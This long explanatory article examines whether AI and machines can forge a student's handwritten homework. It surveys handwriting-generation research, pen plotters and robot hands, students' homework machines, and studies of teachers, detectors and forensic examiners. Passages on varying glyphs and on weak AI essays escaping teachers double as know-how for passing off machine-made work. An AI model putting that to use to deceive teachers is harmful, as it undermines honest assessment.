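| Character error difference | 0.36 | 0.39 (One-DM) | 0.43 | 0.24 (VATr++) |
| FID | 55.25 | 65.90 (Emuru) | 70.07 | 76.28 (VATr++) |
| Handwriting distance | 1.32 | 1.93 (DiffusionPen) | 1.36 | 1.62 (Emuru) |

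HandwritingAgent led on every measure for lines. For words, it led on every measure except readability, where four of its six rivals did better. The language model's planning seems to contribute a good deal. Switching off its extended reasoning raised handwriting distance on words from about 1.4 to 3.7 and tripled the character error difference from 0.43 to 1.31. It is surprising that a model without special training in handwriting can compete with dedicated handwriting programs.

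The scores are weak evidence of whether the writing would fool anyone. Sesay and colleagues report no human judges, and their tables don't show how a second genuine sample by the same person would score, which would be the most useful comparison. Nobody writes a line identically twice, so a real writer wouldn't get an SSIM of 1 either. The Ukrainian study makes the same objection to another image-matching score, which penalises legitimate variation in how one person writes a word. Without a genuine sample for comparison, nobody can tell whether a handwriting distance of 1.32 is close to what the real writer would score.

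Some differences that people notice barely affect the metrics used to evaluate imitations. *SpiS-GAN* (2026) acknowledges that FID and handwriting distance can't fully capture connected strokes, natural slant or consistent letter spacing. Shin and colleagues point out that a path can resemble the real one overall but contain wrong joins and unnatural gaps, and they devised separate scores for those errors.

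For the ninth-grader's worksheet, the mathematics results matter more than the prose results. HandwritingAgent was tested on 250 handwritten expressions from a 2014 recognition competition. A recognition program read only 12% of its versions (about 30) entirely correctly, compared with 2% and 0% for the two rival generators. HandwritingAgent's SSIM was 0.88, its best score on any of the tests, so the expressions looked right in outline even though individual symbols were often unclear. A single misread symbol makes the whole expression count as wrong, and a teacher can use context that the program lacks, so a person may be able to read far more than 12% of them. But the teacher may still have to guess whether a symbol is a 4 or a 9, which may not happen with the student's own work.

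Several other entries in the paper look inconsistent:

- For Chinese lines, HandwritingAgent has an FID of 0.02, against 7.84 for DiffBrush. Two different sets of 250 genuine images would normally differ by more than 0.02 through chance alone. The DiffBrush figure comes from its own developers, because Sesay and colleagues couldn't reproduce the system reliably, and the set-up names a different Chinese dataset from the results.
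- DiffusionPen has exactly the same FID and handwriting distance for words as for lines, 90.17 and 1.93, which suggests a copying error. If so, HandwritingAgent's closest rival on handwriting distance for lines would be Emuru, at 1.97.
- For physics, the table gives 80% of expressions as exactly recognised, but a word error rate of 0.76. If four fifths of the expressions had no errors, the remaining fifth would need an average error rate of 380%. The text also describes physics as more fragile than chemistry, which has an exact recognition rate of only 27%.
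- For chemistry, the character error is 0.01 and the word error 0.91. This could make sense if the first figure is a difference and the program read the real samples equally badly, but the paper doesn't explain it.

None of this invalidates the results on English lines, but the Chinese and science figures are too doubtful to support any conclusion until someone checks them. The researchers have published their code, so others can test the results.

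### The viral homework picture

The most widely shared evidence that AI can copy a student's handwriting is one social media post. On November 21, 2025, a user called sid wrote that he had given Google's image generator a picture of a question and that it had "solved it correctly in my actual handwriting", according to Northeast Herald's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro generates handwritten math solutions, impresses user*. He posted the result, and press reports followed within days. Storyboard18's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro stuns users by solving maths problems* (2025) described the likeness as strikingly accurate, but it was reporting on the same post. NDTV reports that many commenters thought the picture was fake and that the user insisted it was real.

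The picture may well be genuine, but it is one result that its owner chose to share, and only he could judge how closely it matched his writing. Nobody tested whether someone who knew his writing could pick it out from his real pages. The question was also in his handwriting, so the model had a sample of his digits and letters on the page it was answering. The ninth-grader's worksheet is mostly printed, so the model would have to take the style from other pages.

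Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* says the model can produce legible text in images, offer a wider range of fonts and calligraphy, and combine up to 14 input pictures, but it doesn't claim that the model can copy a person's handwriting. A user could at least supply the worksheet and all three old pages together. The output is a picture at up to 4K resolution, which would need tracing before a pen could follow it. Google also embeds an invisible watermark in every image, which matters for detection.

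No systematic test of whether image generators can copy a particular person's handwriting seems to have appeared since. Such a test would be easy to run. Twenty students could each supply three old pages, a model could produce a fourth, and their teachers could compare it with a genuine fourth page that the model hadn't received. Without such a test, the post is a reason to think that the ability might exist, but it doesn't show how often a user would get a result as good.

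### What three pages can't show

A handwriting sample shows some of the shapes a person has made, but a forger also needs to know how those shapes vary. A single "a" doesn't show how much the student's handwriting varies for that letter. If a feature such as the letter's height follows a bell curve, an estimate of its spread is typically off by about half with three examples, and by about 10% even with 50. The student's old pages may contain 50 copies of x and 2, but only two or three of a capital Q or a division sign.

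Developers of handwriting generators tend to look for consistency. *ScriptViT* (2025) reports that its imitations keep a writer's stroke thickness and slant when the text changes. A forgery also needs the right amount of variation. If a generator drew an identical 7 every time, a page with thirty of them would reveal the forgery, even if that 7 matched the student's. Random variation isn't enough, because a person's variation has patterns. The student may close the loop of a 9 when writing slowly and leave it open when hurrying, or write a flatter 2 when it is an exponent.

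One way to get natural irregularity is to reuse characters that people wrote by hand. *From Generation to Matching* (2026) describes a project to imitate one user's Chinese handwriting that switched from generating characters to selecting ones written by many other people. The paper says two of the resulting rows strongly resemble the user's handwriting. Their characters came from 32 and 29 different writers, and no writer supplied more than a fifth of a row. Apparently a row can look like one person's handwriting even if that person wrote none of it. A reader who compares individual characters with the user's own might be less convinced, and the method works only if a large collection contains a suitable version of every symbol.

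The sample has even fewer examples of each join between letters than of each letter. Lower-case letters can form 676 pairs, and a few pages of algebra contain only a small share of them. Shin and colleagues report that rare pairs remain hard to generate even when the system draws each letter well. This isn't a problem if the student prints, but a single page might not show that a student joins "th" and never joins "or".

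Algebra has fewer joined letters than prose, but it has its own spacing problems. A fraction bar has to be long enough for whatever is above and below it, an exponent has to sit at the height this student usually puts it, and the equals signs may or may not line up down the page. Algebra also comes in short pieces, such as "x = 3", and the Ukrainian study found that words of one to three characters were the hardest to make legible and similar to real samples. These words averaged 0.495 on the study's image-matching score, where lower is better, compared with 0.225 for words of ten or more characters.

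A person's style can also include how their writing drifts along a line. *DiffInk* shows generated handwriting in one writer's style, with lines that consistently slope upward from left to right. A generator can learn that kind of regularity fairly easily from a few lines, provided it produces whole lines and not separate words. On lined paper the drift is usually subtler. The student may start on the line, rise above it by the middle and squeeze in the last few symbols before the margin. A generator can reproduce the squeezing only if it accounts for where the paper ends.

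Changes over a whole page are even harder to imitate, and the tests described above score only words, lines or single expressions. Graves's network treated every line as a separate sequence, so it could not carry anything it learned from one line to the next. A real ninth-grader's writing may get larger, looser and more slanted between problem 1 and problem 10, as the hand tires or it gets late. A system that generated each answer separately would not reproduce that change. To do so, it would have to learn from complete pages in the order the student wrote them, and three pages provide only three examples, or two if the student wrote one in different conditions.

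## Can a machine write the page with a real pen?

A machine that holds a pen in a clamp can draw a given path in ink quite easily, and several students have used such machines for homework. Writing with a loosely gripped pen, as people do, is much harder for a robot. No robot hand seems to have written a full page that way.

### Printing, plotting and pen pressure

The easiest way to get a picture of handwriting onto paper is to print it. As *Teaching Robots To Draw* (Kotani and Tellex) explains, an inkjet printer moves its head back and forth and sprays ink wherever the picture needs it. On each pass over an x, it deposits a thin slice of both diagonals, so it never draws either one as a single stroke. The page may look right from a distance, but it lacks the groove that a ballpoint pen presses into the paper, which a finger can often feel on the back of the sheet.

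A pen plotter can write the page with a real pen. One motor moves the pen across the page, another moves it up and down the page, and a third lifts and lowers it. *Distinguishing Characteristics of Robotic Writing* (Dumitra, Guzowski and colleagues, 2018) describes writing robots that work along three such axes at once. Software sends the plotter a list of positions. To draw an x that is 4 mm wide and 6 mm tall, the pen goes to (0, 0), comes down, moves to (4, 6) and lifts. It then goes to (0, 6), comes down, moves to (4, 0) and lifts again. The plotter draws a curve as a series of very short straight lines.

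Machines that write with a pen are much older than AI. Dumitra and colleagues trace robotic handwriting to the 18th century and commercial signature machines to the 1940s. *Chinese Girl Finds a Way Out of Tedious Homework* (Victor and May, 2019) reports that American presidents since Harry Truman have used these signature machines, called autopens, for their correspondence. Unlike an autopen, which repeats one signature, a plotter will follow any path its software supplies.

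Ordinary computer fonts describe the outline of each letter, which a printer fills in. A pen that followed the outline would draw hollow letters, so plotter software uses single-line fonts, in which each stroke is one line.

A plotter that lowers its pen to a fixed height presses too hard where the page bulges and skips where it dips. A spring or rubber band in the lifting mechanism helps by letting the pen give a little. Writing fast makes the frame vibrate, which shows in the strokes. According to Hackaday (2023), one page can require thousands of pen lifts, which wear out the small motors that hobbyists often use.

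Even a smoothly running plotter leaves marks that differ from a person's. Dumitra and colleagues compared six people's handwriting with a robot's imitations of it. The robot pressed evenly throughout, and its copies of the same letter matched exactly when overlaid. In *Research on Stroke Mark Features of Machine Imitative Signature and Handwritten Signature*, Li and Lian examined signatures under a microscope and found that a machine's ink dots, indentations and stroke widths repeated regularly, while a person's varied.

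The matching letters and the even pressure have different causes. Letters match when the software sends the same path each time, so better software can fix that on the same plotter. Varying the pressure requires a machine that can control how hard it presses and a path that includes a force for every point. The ninth-grader's old pages are photographs, so the software can at best roughly estimate the force from the width and darkness of the ink.

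### Turning a picture into a path

Image generators produce pictures, but a plotter needs pen strokes. In 2019 Kotani and Tellex, at Brown University, built a system that learned to convert pictures of handwriting into strokes. It worked out a plausible stroke order itself, whereas most earlier writing robots needed a person to supply one.

The picture is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. At each step, the system outputs three values: how far to move the pen sideways, how far to move it up or down, and whether it should touch the surface. The system uses two neural networks. The global model uses the whole picture to select where a stroke should start. The local model then follows the stroke by selecting the next position within a 5-by-5 window around the pen. When the stroke ends, the global model selects a new starting point, and the process repeats until the pen has drawn the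 whole picture.

The small window makes the choice much easier, because the local model has 25 options at each step instead of the 10,000 in the whole grid. It also helps the system with unfamiliar writing, since a short piece of curve looks much the same in Japanese as in English. After Kotani and Tellex trained the networks on 10,000 Japanese characters, the system could also draw Greek, Hindi, Tamil and English cursive.

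Crossings are the hard part, as with the x in the previous section. The local model has a memory of its recent moves, so if the pen reaches a crossing from the north, the model can predict that it should probably leave to the south. The memory made little difference, though. On characters that the system hadn't seen in training, it scored 96.5% for drawing each stroke in one continuous movement, and 95.3% without the memory. Without the local model, the score fell to 17%. The measure compares the shape of each drawn stroke with that of a real one, so a stroke drawn backwards would still count as correct, but Kotani and Tellex report that the order and direction were right in almost all cases.

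They also tried the system on two real robots. One, Baxter, held a marker fixed rigidly to its gripper, and its position errors visibly distorted the characters. The other, Movo, moved more precisely and copied the pictures closely. The robots wrote "hello" in ten languages and copied a sketch of the Mona Lisa on a whiteboard. In Brown University's *Brown undergraduate researcher teaches robots handwriting and drawing* (2019), Kotani says the continuous strokes make it hard for people to tell whether a robot or a human did the writing, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

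The system would need a lot of adapting for a homework page. If it shrank a page with 30 lines of writing to 100 pixels high, each line would be only about three pixels tall, so it would have to cut the page into many small pieces and join the results. It also first thins every pen stroke to a width of one pixel, which loses the ink's information about pressure. A generator that produces a stroke path directly, such as HandwritingAgent, avoids the conversion.

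### Students who have used plotters

The fullest account of a homework plotter is *Homework Machine* (Devadath P R, 2023), written by the student who built it. His course required him to copy almost 100 pages of lab records by hand from a PDF in one semester. He fitted a pen to his 3D printer and had it write the text in a ready-made single-line font. His lab teacher caught him because each letter looked the same every time, the writing was too perfect, and it didn't look like his. The teacher told him to write out the 100 pages again by hand.

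He built a better version instead. In June 2022 he recorded several variants of every character in his own handwriting, and wrote a program that laid out the text and varied the letters at random. The same teacher signed off the lab record. Devadath says this was because the writing looked completely different from the machine writing the teacher had seen before. But another teacher, who knew Devadath's handwriting, easily recognised that the writing wasn't his. Devadath says he used the machine's handwriting for months and most of his teachers never complained.

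The two teachers may have been judging different things. The first had a particular machine-made page in mind, and the new one didn't resemble it. The second compared the page with the student's real handwriting. That is the harder test, and the ninth-grader's page has to pass it.

All of this is Devadath's account, and nobody seems to have checked it with the teachers. Hackaday reported that teachers hadn't noticed so far, which is more flattering than what Devadath wrote.

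The 2022 machine is also weak evidence about what AI can do. Its text came from a PDF, so it didn't have to read a worksheet, solve problems or word the answers. Its program produced the handwriting by replaying and varying recordings, without a learned model. Devadath's 2023 plans include an app that would get answers from ChatGPT, but a machine-learning model for the handwriting was still only an idea he wanted readers' opinions on. With the 2022 machine, he also had to clamp the book in place, turn each page and restart the machine, so it was far from automating the whole task.

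Recording several versions of each character only partly solves the problem of identical letters. With three versions of a 7 and thirty 7s on the page, each version appears about ten times. Devadath concluded that choosing at random among recordings wasn't ideal, and he planned to alter each stroke slightly instead. His first attempt at joined-up writing was also flawed, because the tail of one letter only touched the start of the next.

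A pupil in Harbin, in north-eastern China, did something similar in 2019 with a machine she had bought for just over 800 yuan (about $120). She was about 15 and used it over the Lunar New Year holiday for homework such as copying textbook passages, according to the journalist Zhang in *Chinese schoolgirl shamed for using robot to write homework*. Her mother was surprised that she had finished all her copying in two days, then found the machine while cleaning her room and smashed it. None of the reports mentions a teacher noticing.

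*Student uses writing robot for assignment* (Wang, 2019) cites a retailer of these machines who says that they write about 40 words a minute and that most of his customers are students. He adds that it isn't hard to tell the machine's writing from a person's, because the machine's is flawless. Teachers may be customers too. AsiaNews' *A robot that does homework sparks controversy in China* quotes a social media user who described herself as a teacher and said she had used one for over a year, after spending a week writing thousands of characters to make a font.

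In a series of TikTok videos from early 2023, a user gave an assignment to ChatGPT, copied the answer into a program that controls a 3D printer, and had the printer write it out with a pen. One video shows mathematics homework. PC Gamer's *This genius student uses the power of AI and a 3D printer* called the handwriting "just a little too perfect" to fool a teacher, though nobody seems to have tested it on one. The article also argues that setting up the equipment takes longer than doing the homework.

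The videos are an example of the tool-chain reading. Software has since become much better at the steps before the pen touches the paper. A plotter would follow a path from a modern handwriting generator just as it follows a 2019 font, so the same machine could produce writing that looks far more like the student's.

### Why a loose pen is harder

A clamp holds the pen at a fixed angle and distance from the machine, so moving the clamp by 1 mm moves the tip by 1 mm. If the question means a robot that holds the pen in its fingers, the pen can slip, roll or tilt, and pressing it against the paper pushes it back into the hand. Pressing too lightly leaves gaps in the line, while pressing too hard can bend the stroke or loosen the grip.

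*Grip, Trace, Write* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained to write with a pen in a physics simulation. The simulated robot has an arm, a wrist and a hand with 25 finger joints, and each attempt starts with the pen already between its fingers. The training has three stages.

The controller learns to hold the pen before it learns to write. If the pen can slip during writing, missing ink could result from either a failed grip or a wrong arm movement, and the training signal can't distinguish between them. The researchers therefore started with 240 examples of the grip, then had the controller practise holding the pen with the hand still, with the hand moving and while scribbling on paper.

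In the second stage, the controller learns to imitate arm and wrist movements calculated by inverse kinematics, which works out how the joints must move to bring the pen tip to a given point. This resembles learning from demonstration, in which a robot trains on recordings of people doing the task, often by remote control. The researchers also knocked the robot slightly off course in some examples so that the controller would learn to recover.

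An imitator has little reason to become better than whatever it imitates, so the last stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries things out and gets a numerical reward for good results. The reward at each moment is:

r = 1000ΔC − 500ΔP − 200ΔE − 300Δτ + 5000(d₁ − d₂) − D

Each Δ is a change since the previous moment. C is how much of the target line the ink has covered in the right order, P is the amount of ink in the wrong place, E is the average error in pressing force, and τ is the time used. The distances d₁ and d₂ run from the pen tip to the next unfinished point, before and after the move, so moving closer raises the controller's score. D is a penalty for dropping the pen or stopping too early. If C runs from 0 to 1, covering another 1% of a letter adds 10 points, and misplaced ink equal to 1% of the expected amount subtracts 5.

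The next unfinished point lies 1.5 mm below the surface of the paper, so the controller can't get the full reward for moving closer to it if the pen stays above the page. The researchers also kept the average finger movements fixed during this stage, because the controller might otherwise have loosened its grip to write slightly better.

The result was tested with 50 attempts at each of eight tasks. Completion is the share of the target with ink within 1 mm, drawn in the right order. Precision is the share of the ink within 1 mm of the target.

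| Simulated task | Completion | Precision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 95.0% | 86.5% | 4.7 seconds |
| Single capital letters | 95.8% | 89.3% | 5.7 seconds |
| English words | 89.8% | 80.3% | 20.6 seconds |
| Cursive | 86.8% | 69.6% | 7.7 seconds |
| Mean of all eight tasks | 94.8% | 87.6% | 7.7 seconds |

The overall means include straight lines, circles, other shapes and Chinese characters. For the four kinds of writing in the table, the averages are about 92% and 81%. In cursive, 30% of the ink was more than 1 mm from where it should have been. The controller did about as well on 20 English words it hadn't been trained on, which suggests it had learned to follow new paths rather than just memorising old ones.

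Inverse kinematics alone was already fairly good, with 92.0% completion and 80.6% precision. Reinforcement learning helped most with pressure, reducing the average force error from 0.54 to 0.36 newtons. The requested forces were mostly between 0.9 and 2.5 newtons.

These scores would be lower on a homework page, where the writing is much smaller. The digits and capitals in the test were 50 to 65 mm tall, and the words 20 to 35 mm. An error of 1 mm hardly shows at that size, but lined paper leaves room for letters of perhaps 3 mm, and the same error would be a third of their height. A controller could score 100% by this measure and still write illegibly at normal size.

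Speed is a problem too. At 20.6 seconds a word, the robot would take about 103 minutes to write 300 words, while a plotter running at the retailer's 40 words a minute would take seven and a half. The robot might go faster on lined paper, where smaller words mean shorter strokes, but it would also have to be more precise.

The simulated robot has no camera. Its controller receives the state of the hand and pen and the next stretch of the path, with the height, force and timing at every point. The letter shapes come from fonts, and most of the pressure patterns come from recordings of people writing on a tablet. Another program would have to supply the path and pressure needed to copy the ninth-grader's handwriting. Nobody has yet shown that the controller works on a physical hand, where friction and worn parts could cause errors that the simulation leaves out.

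### A real hand writes "hello"

In *Rapid Learning of Dexterous In-Hand Pen Writing through Real-Time Jacobian Estimation*, Stewart, Toshimitsu and Katzschmann (2026) used a physical robot, the ORCA hand. Motors pull on tendons to move its 17 joints. The hand holds a pen roughly as a person does and writes by moving its thumb, index and middle fingers, which have ten joints between them.

The difficulty is knowing how each joint moves the tip of the pen. Stewart and colleagues didn't build a model of the hand or train it in simulation. The controller works out the relationship while the hand is moving and stores it in a table called a Jacobian:

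ẋ = J q̇

Here q̇ is the speed of each of the ten joints, ẋ is the speed of the pen tip across and along the page, and J is a table of 20 numbers, two for each joint. Whenever a camera sees the tip move, the controller compares the movement with what J predicted and corrects J. For one joint and one direction, the correction is:

J ← J + (ẋ − Jq̇) × pq̇ / (pq̇² + r)

The value p stands for how uncertain the current J is, and r for how noisy the camera's measurements are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that J is 0.5 mm per degree and the joint turns at 2 degrees a second. The predicted speed is 1 mm a second, but the camera measures 0.6. If p is 1 and r is 4, the correction is −0.4 × 2 / 8, or −0.1, so J drops to 0.4. The measurement alone would give a J of 0.3, but the controller moves only halfway there because the measurement might be wrong.

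Each run begins with the fingers moving through six preset poses for about 18 seconds, which gives the controller a first estimate of J. The hand then starts writing, and the controller corrects J about 15 times a second. Ten joints are more than the controller needs to move the tip in two directions, so it uses the spare freedom of movement to pull the fingers back towards their original grip. When the researchers switched this off, four of ten runs failed and two more became much less accurate.

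Learning during the writing also matters. When the controller stopped updating J after the first 18 seconds, the pen wandered off the path in two of three runs. When it stopped after about 30 seconds of actual writing, all four runs finished with normal accuracy. Continued learning still helps when the pen slips. During a 31-minute run through the alphabet in the air, a sudden finger movement pushed the pen about 20 mm off course in the middle of the K, and the controller recovered without help.

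The hand wrote "hello" and several single letters and shapes on paper with an average error of 0.67 mm. The researchers say that, as far as they know, no humanlike hand had previously written arbitrary one-stroke shapes using only its fingers. An earlier hand wrote with a smaller error but was evaluated only on the letter S. The researchers measured the error with the same camera system that guides the pen and did not measure the ink separately.

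The set-up makes writing easier for the robot. A soft sleeve makes the pen about four times as thick, and a marker on the pen lets the camera track its position. The researchers supply the letter shapes in advance, and a robot arm moves the hand to the next letter along a programmed route. The controller doesn't adjust the pen's height, which drifts by 2 to 3 mm, so the hand can't write on a sheet lying flat on a hard desk. The researchers folded or taped the paper so that it bulged upwards by about a centimetre and stayed in contact with the tip.

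It also can't lift the pen between strokes unless the arm helps, so it can't dot an i on its own. This is a bigger problem in algebra, where +, = and usually x take two strokes. The pen moves at only 0.8 mm a second, and doubling the speed made the writing unreliable. Each of the 26 letters it wrote in the air took about 72 seconds. At that rate, 300 five-letter words would take about 30 hours, although letters small enough for lined paper would take less time.

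The simulated robot in *Grip, Trace, Write* controls its pressure and lifts the pen between strokes, but it has never written on paper. The real hand in the ORCA experiment wrote on paper without controlling the pen's height or pressure. Combining the methods might solve some of these problems, but the robot would still need to be given a path for the pen to follow. Neither study has the robot check its finished writing for mistakes.

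### The Bristol ratings

In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani tested whether a robot's writing seems human to the people watching it. In their study, based at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, 22 people used a stylus on a touchscreen to steer a simulated robot arm through the capital and lower-case letters. They followed templates that fixed the shape, size and order of the strokes. After discarding faulty attempts, the researchers had 3,142 recordings of position, timing and force.

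Kenan and colleagues' method uses 20 Gaussians, like Graves's network, but it calculates the average position and force at every moment of each stroke instead of sampling movements at random. Averaging can go badly wrong if people write a letter in different ways, but here they had all traced the same template. This produced one smooth path for each letter.

A separate group of 21 people in Paris watched a simulated robot draw the letters on a screen. They rated each letter on a scale from the original font to human writing. Converted to a scale of 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 71.5, with a standard deviation of 22.6, and 81% were above the midpoint. Individual raters' averages ranged from 50 to 96. The lower-case o scored highest, at 84, and the capital F lowest, at 57.

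The score of 71.5 doesn't measure how many people the writing would fool. The raters knew they were watching a robot and judged its movements together with the finished letter, whereas a teacher sees only the page. They also didn't rate any human or plain font letters for comparison, so nobody knows whether real handwriting would have scored 75 or 95.

The ratings are even weaker evidence about whether a machine can copy a particular student's handwriting. The paths are averages of up to 22 people tracing a template, so they aren't in anyone's own handwriting, and the raters had no student's writing to compare them with. The method also produces only one path for each letter, so every "a" on a full page would be the same. The lab teacher caught Devadath's first machine by noticing that kind of repetition.

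## Would the teacher notice?

A calculus solution two years early would stand out to a teacher marking the ninth-grader's page. The prose might also be too polished, or the handwriting might not match last week's. Even if the content, prose and handwriting all seem fine, the page could still be much better than anything the student has done at the board in class.

No controlled study seems to have tested whether teachers can pick out AI-made handwritten homework. Researchers have tested teachers on typed text, ordinary people on pictures of generated handwriting, and forensic document examiners on robot-written pages. Most of these tests leave out a class teacher's main advantage, knowing the student.

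### Typed answers

In the most realistic experiment, the markers didn't know they were taking part. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) entered 33 invented students for at-home psychology exams at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote all 63 submitted answers, which made up about 5% of the total in each of five modules. Some were short answers and others were 1,500-word essays. The researchers removed stray reference lists but otherwise left the wording alone.

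The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) for any kind of misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two. On average, the invented students scored about half a grade boundary higher than the real ones, though they did worse in the one final-year module, which had only three AI essays.

AI was in the news every day, and the markers' department had told them to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true, material the course hadn't covered, and references that didn't support the claims. But the marking was anonymous, so they couldn't compare an answer with the student's earlier work. Scarfe and colleagues also suspected that many of the real students had used AI, which would have made the invented students harder to pick out.

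In the first of two experiments in *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 89 trainee schoolteachers in Germany each read four essays, knowing that AI had written half of them. They recognised 45.1% of the ChatGPT essays and 53.7% of the student essays, which is no better than guessing.

The second experiment used 200 experienced teachers, mostly from Britain and North America, who knew only that some of the essays came from AI. They recognised 37.8% of the AI essays and 73.0% of the student essays. These rates differed greatly between strong and weak writing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for one essay at level 2 and one at level 4 of a scale from 0 to 5, and matched them with student essays at the same levels.

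| Essays that experienced teachers attributed to AI | Written by ChatGPT | Written by a student |
|---|---|---|
| Weak essays | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Strong essays | 64.5% | 37.0% |

The experienced teachers evidently had some idea of what strong AI writing looks like. They caught nearly two thirds of the strong ChatGPT essays, though they also wrongly suspected more than a third of the strong students. They couldn't tell weak ChatGPT essays from weak student essays at all. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest that the teachers didn't realise AI could write badly on request. *(How) Can I Tell If ChatGPT Wrote My Students' Assignments?*, a TESOL guide for language teachers, similarly reports that teachers tend to take errors as a sign of a student author. A lost minus sign is therefore poor evidence that the ninth-grader did the work.

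These percentages depend heavily on which essays the teachers read. All 200 teachers read the same two ChatGPT essays, and a different pair might have been easier or harder to recognise. The student essays were by 11th-graders in Germany and Switzerland writing in a foreign language, so their mistakes may also have been unfamiliar to British and American teachers.

Both groups were overconfident. The trainees were about 77% confident but right about 49% of the time, and the experienced teachers were about 80% confident but right about 55% of the time.

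More recent studies have found similar results. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a 2025 experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly identified whether a student or AI had written an average of 2.7 out of 4 texts, compared with the 2 expected from guessing. Those who received only AI-written texts did worst, perhaps because they expected a mixture, as a teacher might with a pile of homework.

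AI text is easier to spot in such experiments than in real marking because the judges are told it is there. Participants in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* knew that AI had written one of the texts, and the researchers question whether they would have noticed otherwise. The unsuspecting markers at Reading flagged 6% of the AI answers, a far smaller share than the teachers in Fleckenstein and colleagues' experiments did. The two studies used different texts and judges, though, so the warning may explain only part of the gap.

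Practice with AI seems to help more than teaching experience does. In a test described in *Beyond Detection* (2026), five people who regularly used language models for writing judged whether AI had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. Their majority vote was wrong about only one. They recognised words that AI overuses, but also considered clarity, originality and formality, and they could still identify text from o1-pro, which OpenAI had just released. A teacher who uses chatbots every day might therefore do much better than the teachers in the earlier experiments. But this result combined five people's judgments, while a teacher may be marking alone, and a page of algebra contains far less prose than an article.

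Most signs of AI writing are of little use on the ninth-grader's worksheet. RSC Education's *How to spot when your learners use AI tools*, aimed at science teachers, lists stock phrases, repeated ideas, perfect punctuation and a lack of personal voice, but the worksheet might contain only two sentences. The worksheet's factual errors and methods are more informative, and a mathematics teacher can judge those without knowing anything about chatbots.

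AI-text detectors have the same difficulty, and somebody would first have to type out the handwritten page. Many teachers use detectors for other work. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey of US public school teachers of grades 6 to 12 in which 43% used them regularly and another 27% had tried them. It also cites a study of 14 detectors whose error rates varied widely. At worst, a detector wrongly flagged half of the human-written texts or missed all of the AI-written ones. Other researchers found that detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of English texts by non-native writers as AI-generated.

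*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* is more positive, arguing that detectors are quite good at recognising text straight from a chatbot. Text written partly by a person and partly by AI is harder to detect. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), a test of the detector Turnitin on 81 essays suggested that it may overstate light use of AI and understate heavy use.

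### The handwriting

Untrained people can find it very hard to tell generated handwriting from real handwriting on a screen. *One-Shot Diffusion Mimicker for Handwritten Text Generation* (2024) reports a test of its model, One-DM, in which people sorted images of handwriting into real and generated. They were right 49.05% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

These people only had to decide whether the writing looked human. A teacher who has seen the student's writing all year has a task more like that of Xiong and colleagues' automatic evaluators, which rarely matched One-DM's imitations to the intended writer. Devadath found that one teacher accepted his homework machine's forgery, but another who knew his handwriting later recognised it.

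Forensic document examiners are trained to compare handwriting for courts and police. Dumitra and colleagues gave four of them documents that a robot had written for Bond, a company that sold robot-written letters. The examiners could distinguish the robot's work from human writing by comparing it with genuine samples. The researchers warn that an untrained person could mistake the documents for genuine letters. Four examiners are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the documents all came from one company's machine from before 2018.

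Nobody knows how well examiners would detect handwriting generated by current AI. In 2025, OSAC, a US organisation that develops standards for forensic science, called for experiments on whether examiners can tell AI-generated handwriting from natural writing. Its *Implications of Artificial Intelligence-generated handwriting/signatures* stated that nobody had yet done any. OSAC gave the research high priority and was particularly concerned about copies, where the examiner doesn't have the original document.

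OSAC's *Detection of Machine Writing versus Human Writing* (2026) treats pages that a machine writes with a pen as a separate problem, on which there is limited research. A forged homework page could involve both problems if AI designed the letter shapes and a plotter drew them.

A handwriting examiner first checks whether the writing is original and natural, and whether there is enough of it to judge. The examiner then compares it with known samples, weighs the similarities and differences, and has a second examiner check the conclusion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says the known samples should include several examples of the same type of writing from roughly the same period, because a person's handwriting changes over time.

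Handwriting examiners look at how fluent and steady the strokes are, how hard the writer presses, and how much the letters vary. According to the US Department of Justice, a basic principle of the field is that nobody can exactly duplicate their own writing. Layout is also evidence, and *Forensic document examination and algorithmic handwriting analysis of Judahite biblical period inscriptions*, which applies modern methods to ancient writing on pottery, lists margins, spacing, alignment and the relative size of letters.

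A photograph loses much of the evidence about pressure, because the teacher can't feel the back of the sheet or tilt it under a lamp to see the grooves. It also rules out analysing the ink or examining the strokes under a microscope. Line quality is visible only if the picture is sharp enough. Letter shapes, spacing and repeated letters survive best, so the teacher can still tell from an uploaded page whether the writing resembles the student's.

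Examining the page doesn't always settle the matter either. A commenter on Schneier's *Credible Handwriting Machine* (2023) suggested checking the back of the page for signs of a plotter's constant pressure, but another replied that a pen leaves such marks only when the paper lies on something soft. In *An examination of handwritten signatures forged using photosensitive signature stamp*, four examiners reached different opinions about signatures that had grooves in a few of the strokes. The researchers recommend combining microscopy with ink analysis, which schools are unlikely to do for homework.

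In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) tested how well 86 practising examiners could compare handwriting using scans at 300 pixels per inch instead of the original paper. Each comparison had one disputed sample, usually about half a page, and up to five samples by a known writer. The examiners didn't know how often the known writer had written the disputed sample.

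| Examiners' conclusion | When the writer was the same | When the writers were different |
|---|---|---|
| Same writer | 54.0% | 3.1% |
| Probably the same writer | 34.3% | 4.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Probably a different writer | 2.1% | 47.8% |
| Different writer | 1.1% | 29.6% |

The examiners were rarely wrong, but they often didn't reach a definite conclusion. When the writers were different, the examiners said so definitely less than a third of the time. Hicklin and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to rule out a writer with only a few samples. They had also chosen people with similar handwriting and left out the easy cases.

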